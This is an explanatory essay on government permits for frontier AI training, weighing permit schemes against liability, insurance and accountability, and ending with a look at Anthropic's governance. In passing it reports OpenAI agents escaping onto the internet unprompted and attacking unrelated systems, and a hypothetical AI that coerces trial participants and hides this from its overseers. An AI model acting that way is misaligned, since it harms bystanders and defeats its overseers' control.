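# Government permits for frontier AI training and the case for holding developers to account

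## Frontier training runs and the ways a state can oversee them

A frontier AI permit would be government permission that a developer legally needs before training or releasing one of the most capable AI models. Governments already require something similar for new medicines and nuclear reactors. The United States has no such law for AI, although senators, researchers and, for a time, the head of OpenAI have called for one since 2023. Their proposals differ on which step in a model's life cycle should require a permit.

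### From chips to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) lists their makers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among the companies that build the largest models.

Gregory Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) explains that a developer first needs a cluster of thousands of specialized chips, which it may own or rent from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. The training run, in which the model learns from data, takes weeks or months of computation on that cluster. The model starts as an enormous set of random numbers and can do nothing useful. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word (or part of a word) with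 the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right guess more likely. After trillions of such guesses, the model can write software and pass the bar exam. The numbers are called weights, and anyone with a copy of them has the model.

After this process, a model is good at continuing text but awkward to use for much else, so developers keep training it. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, they give the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust the weights toward whatever scored well. The company's own staff then test the model and use it in their work, and the company may later release it. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model through a website, so that it can still alter the model or switch it off. Or it can post the weights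 for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, after which nobody can recall them.

Laws and proposals usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The figure that recurs in American proposals is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second would need at least 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform that many. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take 29 days.

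FLOP is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test, using the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, but it is still a proxy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a very large amount of computation as a first way to pick out models that might be dangerous, and warned that better data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. A legislator who adopts the measure also has to decide whether to count the operations spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

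### Degrees of oversight

A state that wants some say over all this has a range of options. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Self-regulation: companies write and enforce their own safety rules, and the state can only watch and persuade.
2. Disclosure: the state can make developers publish their safety rules and test results for outsiders to read.
3. Notification: the state can make developers tell it about a training run or a release, sometimes in advance, but cannot stop either.
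4. Audit: the state can have examiners check a developer's claims against its records and its models.
5. Approval before release: the state can keep a finished model from the public until officials have reviewed the evidence of its safety.
6. Approval before training: the state can stop a developer from making the model at all until officials are satisfied with the plan.
7. Prohibition: the state can forbid a kind of model, or any run above a certain size, with no application for the developer to make.

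The order reflects how much the state can stop, not how much a rule burdens the developer. A thorough audit may well be a heavier burden than a permit that an office grants in a week.

Actual laws combine degrees of oversight. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, mostly requires disclosure, with some checking. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a design in which companies devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The clearest American example of approval before release is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to go through a federal evaluation or pay $1 million for each day that a model operated without clearance, according to Nextgov/FCW's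 *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

A state can also require approval at more than one stage. Smith illustrates this with the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where training happens, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A simpler scheme could grant a single license before development begins, which the developer would keep only while meeting its conditions. Or the law could require a license only for release, and make that license depend on how safely and securely the developer had trained the model.

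A release-only license requires just one decision over a model's whole history, but it leaves two gaps. Smith points out that a foreign state can steal a model from a poorly secured cluster during training, and refusing the license later does not get the model back. A company could also use a model internally for as long as it liked without ever applying to release it.

### Permits and accountability

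People who want permits for AI often say they want accountability, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European Union institutions, Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor might be a minister or a public agency; here it is an AI developer. The forum might be a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

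The word "may" matters because Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone imposes it, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences can include a ruined reputation as well as fines, and they can come from someone other than the forum that judged the conduct, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament acts on the findings.

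On this definition, publication is not enough, because when a company posts its test results on a website, no particular body has to read them, question the company or act on its answers. But the duty to explain does not have to come from a statute. Bovens allows for informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits.

A permit is a legal condition on something the developer has not yet done, while accountability, as Bovens defines it, concerns past conduct. A state could therefore require permits with hardly any accountability. An office might grant them to anyone who files a form and pays a fee, or a minister might approve a training run as a favor to the company. In either case, the developer gets its permit without justifying anything to anyone. If the office never checks on the developer afterward, its later conduct goes unexamined too.

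Accountability without permits is more familiar, because the law treats most businesses this way. A developer trains and releases whatever models it chooses. If a model then does harm, a court or regulator can demand the developer's records, question its executives and order it to pay.

A single procedure can combine permits with accountability. Bovens counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences of being held to account, and adds that accountability is also about prevention. An agency that examines a developer's record, hears its justification and then refuses to renew its permit is both holding the developer to account and controlling what it may do next. Whether a permit scheme works that way depends on its procedure, not on whether the bill's title includes the word "license".

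Bovens traces the word "accountability" to 1085, when William I made the landowners of England give a count of what they owned. Since then the relationship has reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. A permit office would be one of those authorities, so it would need its own forum to answer to.

### The permit idea from 2023 to January 2025

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea of licensing to wide notice on May 16, 2023, in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. He suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for developing or releasing a model whose capabilities pass some threshold (Washington Times, 2023). His proposal covered training as well as release and based the threshold on capabilities, whereas most later proposals based it on computation. The agency he had in mind could also "take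 that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (Cheddar). The law firm Pillsbury counted senators from both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, as supporters of a federal AI agency.

The paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though a note explains that not every author endorsed every claim. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection and wanted government to provide a process for writing safety standards, visibility into what developers were doing, and some means of making developers comply. They considered licensing as one such means, alongside a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations. They were readier to license release than training, and wrote of licensing "the deployment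 and potentially the development" of frontier AI. They named overregulation as a danger and conceded that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for regulatory use.

Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify. On September 8, 2023, they announced a framework for AI legislation with licensing as its first item, as Inside Privacy (2023) reported. Under the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit any company that applied. The requirement also covered models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A separate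 item on liability would let people harmed by AI sue companies. The framework thus proposed both permits and accountability after the fact, and Congress could have adopted either alone.

President Biden chose a milder measure in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which he signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing powerful "dual-use" models or showed an intent to. The companies had to describe current and planned training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing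 clusters had to report those as well. This was notification, in the terms of the list above. Officials could learn of a run before it started, but the reporting duty gave them no power to forbid it.

The order's legal basis, the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, partly explains why Biden stopped there. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies the main provision as section 705, which lets the president gather information, and concludes that a robust system for licensing frontier AI would almost certainly need new legislation. Even the reporting duty went beyond past practice, since the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defense industries. Republican officials and some industry groups questioned whether the section could support a standing obligation.

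Congress did not pass the legislation. In the spring of 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed another framework. The Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment for only the largest models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. The framework never became law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The rescission ended the reporting duty.

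Altman's position had also changed when he testified again in May 2025. He said the country needed to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long," a message Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony.

### US law in December 2026

No federal statute requires a developer to obtain a permit before it trains or releases a frontier model. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites companies to give the government 30 days of access to a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That prohibition does not bind Congress. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe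 models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The firmest duties written specifically for frontier developers are in state law. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, in which developers publish the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The federal government has no permit law, but it has still intervened in release decisions. In 2026, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

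## Why a state might require permission before harm occurs

Even without a permit requirement, a developer has reasons to be careful: it wants to keep its customers and reputation, and it may have to pay for the harm its models do. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine whether the threat of liability is enough: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much liability and regulation each cost to run. Shavell thought societies had on the whole chosen sensibly between the two, leaving everyday accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

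### Shavell's model

The mathematics is in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower p(x), the probability of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the sum of the two costs, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. A company that worries only about the courts minimizes something else:

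x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that victims sue after an accident and y is what the company owns. The last term is the smaller of h and y, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. If q is below 1, or y is below h, the company will generally spend too little on care.

Regulation has a different weakness. In the model, companies must meet a standard of care before they may engage in the activity, much as they would under a permit. But the regulator knows only how dangerous companies are on average, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

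Shavell compared liability and regulation using hypothetical parties that might do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. When the parties had $80,000 in assets and victims sued 90 percent of the time, liability alone worked better than regulation alone. When they had $60,000 and victims sued 50 percent of the time, regulation alone worked better, and adding liability brought no improvement. In the first case, the best policy was to use both and require $70 of care, rather than the $86 that would be required under regulation alone, because the fear of lawsuits led the riskier parties to take more than the minimum care. So a legislator does not usually have to choose between permits and lawsuits.

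### Who knows more about the risk

Developers know their own models better than any official does, which favors liability. Law professor Gabriel Weil emphasizes this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He expects an agency to write some rules that are too strict and others that are too lax, while a developer that has to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it.

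Developers may not know as much more than regulators about the risks as it seems. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Cristian Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because doubts slow the others down. Shavell extended the model to cover a similar case, in which the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not. If companies underestimate the danger, the threat of lawsuits influences them even less, and a standard can correct the mistake.

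Officials could know more than OpenAI or Anthropic about biological weapons or foreign espionage, but it is harder to believe that they know more about why a model misbehaves.

### Whether the developer could pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay what it owes. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. Because the utility can lose no more than its assets, it treats even the worst accident as a $100 million loss.

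The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer. To take invented figures, suppose that a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, so the precaution would be worth $8 billion to society, eight times its price.

Now suppose the developer has $50 billion to lose. It loses the same $50 billion whether the harm comes to $50 billion or $1 trillion, so the precaution saves it 0.8 percent of $50 billion, or $0.4 billion. The precaution costs $1 billion, so the developer skips it. The precaution pays for itself only if the developer has at least $125 billion to lose.

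| What the developer can lose | Chance of a successful suit | Value of the precaution to the developer | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 100% | $0.4 billion | No |
| $125 billion | 100% | $1 billion | Just |
| $1 trillion | 100% | $8 billion | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 10% | $0.8 billion | No |

These figures assume strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that the negligence rule makes the judgment-proof problem less severe, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. If courts required this precaution, a developer that took it would avoid the whole 1 percent risk of paying. The break-even point would then fall to $100 billion, so the developer with $50 billion would still skip the precaution.

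Some real developers have far more than that to lose. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, asked which of them could survive a $20 billion bill, chosen because it is about the most insurance any company can buy. Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay and that startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might have been able to raise the money. When Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market in November 2026, it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on paper, according to the Associated Press, which is 14 times the break-even point in the example.

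But a company's stock market value reflects what investors expect it to earn in the future, and a court cannot distribute that value to victims. If the company's model had just done a trillion dollars of damage, investors might expect little future profit, and the shares could be nearly worthless by the time anyone won a judgment.

This is plainly bad for the victims. Its effect on how careful the developer is is less obvious, because owners who expect a disaster to wipe out their shares have a strong reason to prevent one even if nobody sues. This is a good argument against the example, which counts only damages. It is weaker where nobody can tell whose model caused the harm, or where the scandal hurts every AI company and the one responsible bears only part of the loss. Trout worries about the second case, in which an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident damages the whole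 industry's reputation. The argument also depends on founders judging the danger correctly, and Trout expects overconfidence in such a young industry.

### Whether anyone would sue successfully

The last row of the table assumes that only one such harm in ten leads to a successful suit. Taking the precaution would then reduce expected damages by just $0.8 billion, even for a developer that could pay the full $1 trillion. That developer would skip the precaution unless it feared some other loss.

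The textbook remedy is to raise the damages. In *Liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) says a court should award 1/q times the harm, where q is the chance that the injurer has to pay. In the example, that award would be $10 trillion, which no company has. The developer would need at least $1.25 trillion in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost.

Nobody knows how likely frontier AI developers are to escape liability for harm they cause. Shavell's earlier work lists the usual reasons injurers escape it: the harm is hard to trace, it appears years later, or it is spread over so many people that no one has enough at stake to sue. AI developers do pay when the victims are easy to identify. Anthropic, for example, agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster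 could be too big*. Weil expects most harm from AI to be easier to trace than harm from greenhouse gases, but also describes a hypothetical case in which a suit against Meta would fail. Meta posts a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, OpenAI rushes out a model to stay ahead, and that model hurts someone.

### What each system costs to run

Liability has the advantage on this condition. A court does nothing until someone is hurt, whereas a permit office must examine every applicant, including those that would never have caused harm. But lawsuits are expensive when they do happen, and Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives.

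For frontier AI the advantage is probably small, because few companies can afford the largest training runs and a permit office would have few applications to read. In the example, a permit that forced the developer to take the precaution would leave society $7 billion better off, minus the cost of the office and the cost of any delay to useful models, which is likely to be larger.

Together, the four conditions favor regulation for the largest harms, mainly because nobody could pay for them. Liability works reasonably well for smaller harms to identifiable people.

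### Making liability reach further

Those who prefer liability reply that legislators could strengthen it. According to a Harvard (2026) notice for one of Weil's talks, Weil's proposal combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages.

Strict liability already applies to activities the law calls abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and puts frontier AI development in much the same class. Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide how careful a developer should have been, which is hard to judge when the technology is new. Developers also have a reason to research how to make very capable models safe, which nobody has yet established. Under negligence, they need only follow established safety practices. But strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has,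 and it does not address harm that nobody can trace.

Weil would address the first of these gaps with punitive damages. If a developer could never pay for a catastrophe, courts would charge it for the risk of one whenever a smaller accident reveals that risk. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, which a developer with $50 billion can pay, and the court divides it among the victims as a further $20 million each.

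The punitive award is 200 times the ordinary damages. Courts have resisted such high multiples, and existing law also requires malice or recklessness, which Weil admits would usually be impossible to prove. Legislators could change both rules, but a jury would still have to estimate a number like 0.2 percent. Weil answers that a regulator needs a similar estimate and has to make it earlier, before a failure has provided evidence about the system. This seems right, and it counts against permits.

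The harder problem is that the scheme depends on small accidents happening first. If a small accident reveals the risk in only one case in ten, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones.

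Compulsory insurance would charge the developer in advance. If the developer had to insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $2 billion with it, so the developer would spend $1 billion on the precaution to save $8 billion in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution has been taken. In Shavell's model, companies with full cover take no care if their insurers cannot observe it.

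In any case, nobody sells that much cover. Trout puts the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion. If the developer with $50 billion also bought the maximum $20 billion of insurance, the precaution would be worth $0.56 billion to it, which is still too little. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) also reports that insurers are preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies. According to Sellers, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers are able to cover.

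Trout therefore wants lawmakers to require insurance specifically for catastrophes, which a developer could not provide for itself through a subsidiary. The insurer would ideally be a mutual owned by the developers, and it would have reason to inspect its members and pay for safety research. Weil would go further with something close to a permit, with an insurance company doing the agency's work. A developer could not deploy a dangerous model until it had either found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself.

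The United States has long used pooled insurance for nuclear accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls this the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the 1957 law of that name works. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. Together with the site's insurance and a 5 percent surcharge, this comes to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about the rest.

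No American accident has come close to the limit. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused the public more than $90 billion in damage.

Trout's earlier paper proposed a similar bargain for AI, with strict liability up to a limit that could be as high as $200 billion. In the example, a developer that actually had to pay $200 billion would value the precaution at $1.6 billion and take it. But $200 billion is ten times what insurers will cover, and Trout expects the government to cover the risks that insurers refuse. Pooling would not close the gap either, because five developers sharing a $1 trillion loss would each owe $200 billion.

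Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, and regulators can require them to do it, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe. Weil therefore wants developers to bear the whole risk. More simply, the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability, should not be treated as an alternative to permits because nuclear plants also need a license. Trout does not claim that insurance could fully replace regulation.

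### Why the permit might come before training

Most of these schemes put little pressure on a developer until it deploys a model or the model causes harm. A permit for release would also come late. The case for acting earlier is that a model can be dangerous as soon as it exists.

Model theft is the clearest example. Refusing a release license does not get a stolen model back, as Smith points out, and neither does awarding damages. Even Weil makes an exception for theft, because a developer may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service however much it stands to lose. Weil therefore thinks that security rules and direct government help may be necessary. A training permit would let officials inspect a data center's security before it held anything worth stealing.

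A release license also doesn't cover internal use, which can give a model access to the company's own systems before anyone has finished testing it. Anderljung and colleagues included evading human control among the capabilities that could make a model dangerous, and a model could do that before being sold. A state could require separate approval before staff use a finished model. That rule would be milder than a training permit, but it would not prevent theft during training.

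Money also cannot repair some harms. Shavell's model treats harm as a sum of money, which is a fair approximation for a burned building but not for deaths in an engineered pandemic. Weil notes that a large enough disaster might leave no working court to award damages. These points support acting before harm occurs, but they support a training permit only to the extent that the harm could begin before release.

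Timing also affects how easily officials can refuse. A developer refused a permit after a training run has already paid for months of computation, so it will fight the decision much harder than one refused beforehand. Some safety rules also make sense only if they apply before training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next, but by the time a model is ready for release, any such jump has already happened.

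The main weakness of a training permit is that officials would have to decide before anyone could test the model, so they would be judging a plan and the company behind it. This matters less for security against theft, because officials can inspect locks, networks and staff access without knowing what the model will be able to do.

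## The argument that developers should answer to the state

Shavell's model is about how much harm occurs. If every developer turned out to be careful enough, the model would give the state no reason to step in. Many people would still object that a few executives were deciding how much danger everyone else should live with. Their complaint is about who decides, and it amounts to a short argument:

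1. Frontier development can impose grave risks on people who never agreed to them.
2. Whoever imposes such risks owes an account to the people exposed, or to a body that acts for them.
3. Only a state can force a large company to disclose what it knows and to bear the consequences.
4. So the state should have the power to do both.

"Account" has the meaning Bovens gave it: the developer must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, pass judgment and impose consequences.

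### Risks that other people never agreed to

In July 2026, the public learned that more than a thousand AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

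The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of a biological attack with millions of casualties.

Amodei sells this technology, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would call his warnings a marketing ploy. The premise can hold even if he exaggerates somewhat, because it requires only a credible chance of grave harm. The OpenAI incident was not grave, but it shows how a failure inside one company can affect outsiders, in this case the owners of the attacked systems, who had not agreed to any of it.

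A better objection is that almost everything people do puts strangers at some risk. Drivers, for example, don't ask pedestrians for consent. But the risk from each driver is small, and it goes both ways, since most pedestrians also drive or ride in cars. With frontier AI, a handful of companies impose the risk on everyone else. Drivers also answer to the state, which tests them, fines them and can take away their licenses.

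### Why developers would owe anyone an explanation

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) retells Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, which exists when one party can interfere in another's choices "with impunity and at will". The remedy is "antipower", meaning some control that the weaker party has over the stronger.

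On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the people who run AI companies are decent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience but thinks relying on it is a mistake.

Pettit's definition doesn't fit every danger from AI, however. He counts an act as unjust interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and a developer whose model helps a terrorist has made no such attempt. Hamilton applies the idea to advertising and social media algorithms, which are designed to steer people. It fits frontier developers best where they could also steer people on purpose. Axios reported that Amodei has warned that AI companies could "brainwash" their users.

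In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses a broader idea of power that covers accidents better. Alice has power over Bob if she can significantly affect his interests, options or beliefs, and Lazar counts the risks she exposes him to as well as the harm she does. She must use her power for good ends, follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. Good results don't give her that authority, though they might outweigh its absence.

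Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. On most phones, contact-tracing apps could work properly only through a Bluetooth system that Google and Apple had designed. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not help human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but argues that the public health authorities of democracies should have made that decision.

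Google and Apple could answer that they had only declined to build something, which companies are normally free to do. An AI developer can't use this defense, because it creates the danger in question. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists now seek to set the level of risk society tolerates by themselves. During the Cold War, democratic institutions had a say in such judgments even for nuclear systems.

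Some developers agree that they lack the authority. When Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asked in November 2025 who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). CBS News also quoted him as saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions. Three months later, he said that power had concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Altman is warier of regulation, but he too said in August 2026 that people should "deeply control the future" (Wheatley, 2026).

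The fact that nobody elected AI developers matters only because the risks are so large. The head of a supermarket chain is unelected too, and people generally don't object. Developers' admissions that they have no mandate therefore prove less than they seem to.

A state that claims to act for the people exposed also has a mandate problem, since most of them live in other countries. An American agency answers to American voters. This matters less for a danger like an engineered pandemic, because Americans would be among the victims and an agency that protected them would protect others too. It matters a great deal if a model is dangerous mainly to foreigners. American officials might welcome a model that is good at breaking into other countries' power grids, for example.

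*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate catastrophic AI risk. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their rules. Neither idea gives someone in Nigeria an office to complain to, and Hamilton adds that single countries struggle to hold multinational companies to account. So a state represents foreigners badly, but still better than a developer, which doesn't represent them at all. Foreigners' own governments can at least bargain with Washington.

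### What markets, courts and private examiners can do

Companies already face pressure from customers, employees and judges. Amodei puts much of his hope in what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always took more interest in those practices.

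This probably works, and it costs taxpayers nothing. But the pressure comes from people the company wants something from, such as engineers and customers, and someone whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack may be neither. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

Courts protect bystanders, within the limits that Shavell described, and courts are part of the state. When a judge orders a developer to hand over its records and pay damages, the state is compelling disclosure and imposing consequences. Anyone who thinks lawsuits are enough therefore accepts the argument so far, and disagrees only about which part of the state should hold developers to account.

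It is harder to say whether a private examiner could do it instead. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, from groups such as the AI testing organization METR, the kind of access employees have. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

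Karpf goes too far in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay also calls on governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies, and the June essay asks that government have the power to block releases. Those requests still support Karpf's main point. An evaluator can embarrass a company that has let it in, which Bovens would count as a consequence, but only a state can send evaluators into a company that refuses them.

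### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

A company's board is supposed to hold its executives to account, and Anthropic's is a generous test of whether that is enough, because the founders designed the company's structure partly for this purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before its stock market listing, describes a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It has five classes of shares:

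| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
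| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

People who buy Anthropic on the stock market get Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that, according to the filing, these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Any four of the seven co-founders can decide an ordinary shareholder vote by themselves if they agree on how to use the co-founders' special share. If no majority of them agrees, the special share follows the split among Class A votes.

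The founders could sell or give away almost all of their equity and still keep control. Lichtenberg notes that they could give away as much as 98 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent, which weakens their financial motive for taking risks. The special share disappears only after fewer than three founders have been in the company that holds it for 90 days in a row.

The trust provides the main check. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect most of the board. In October, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. On paper, the directors they elect could dismiss Amodei.

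But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

The trustees also elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's account of the structure before the listing. At that time, the trust's founding agreement was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might have limited the trust's choice of directors.

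Anthropic's leaders therefore do face a body that can question and remove them, which many founders do not. But the people exposed to the risks did not choose that body and cannot replace it. They could buy shares, but their votes would change nothing. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, sees the same problem in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Such a panel can make a company's decisions fairer, but it can't justify the company making them in the first place.

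### Whether governments are fit to ask the questions

Even if only a state can do this job, it might do it badly. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own safety rules. He says requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out.

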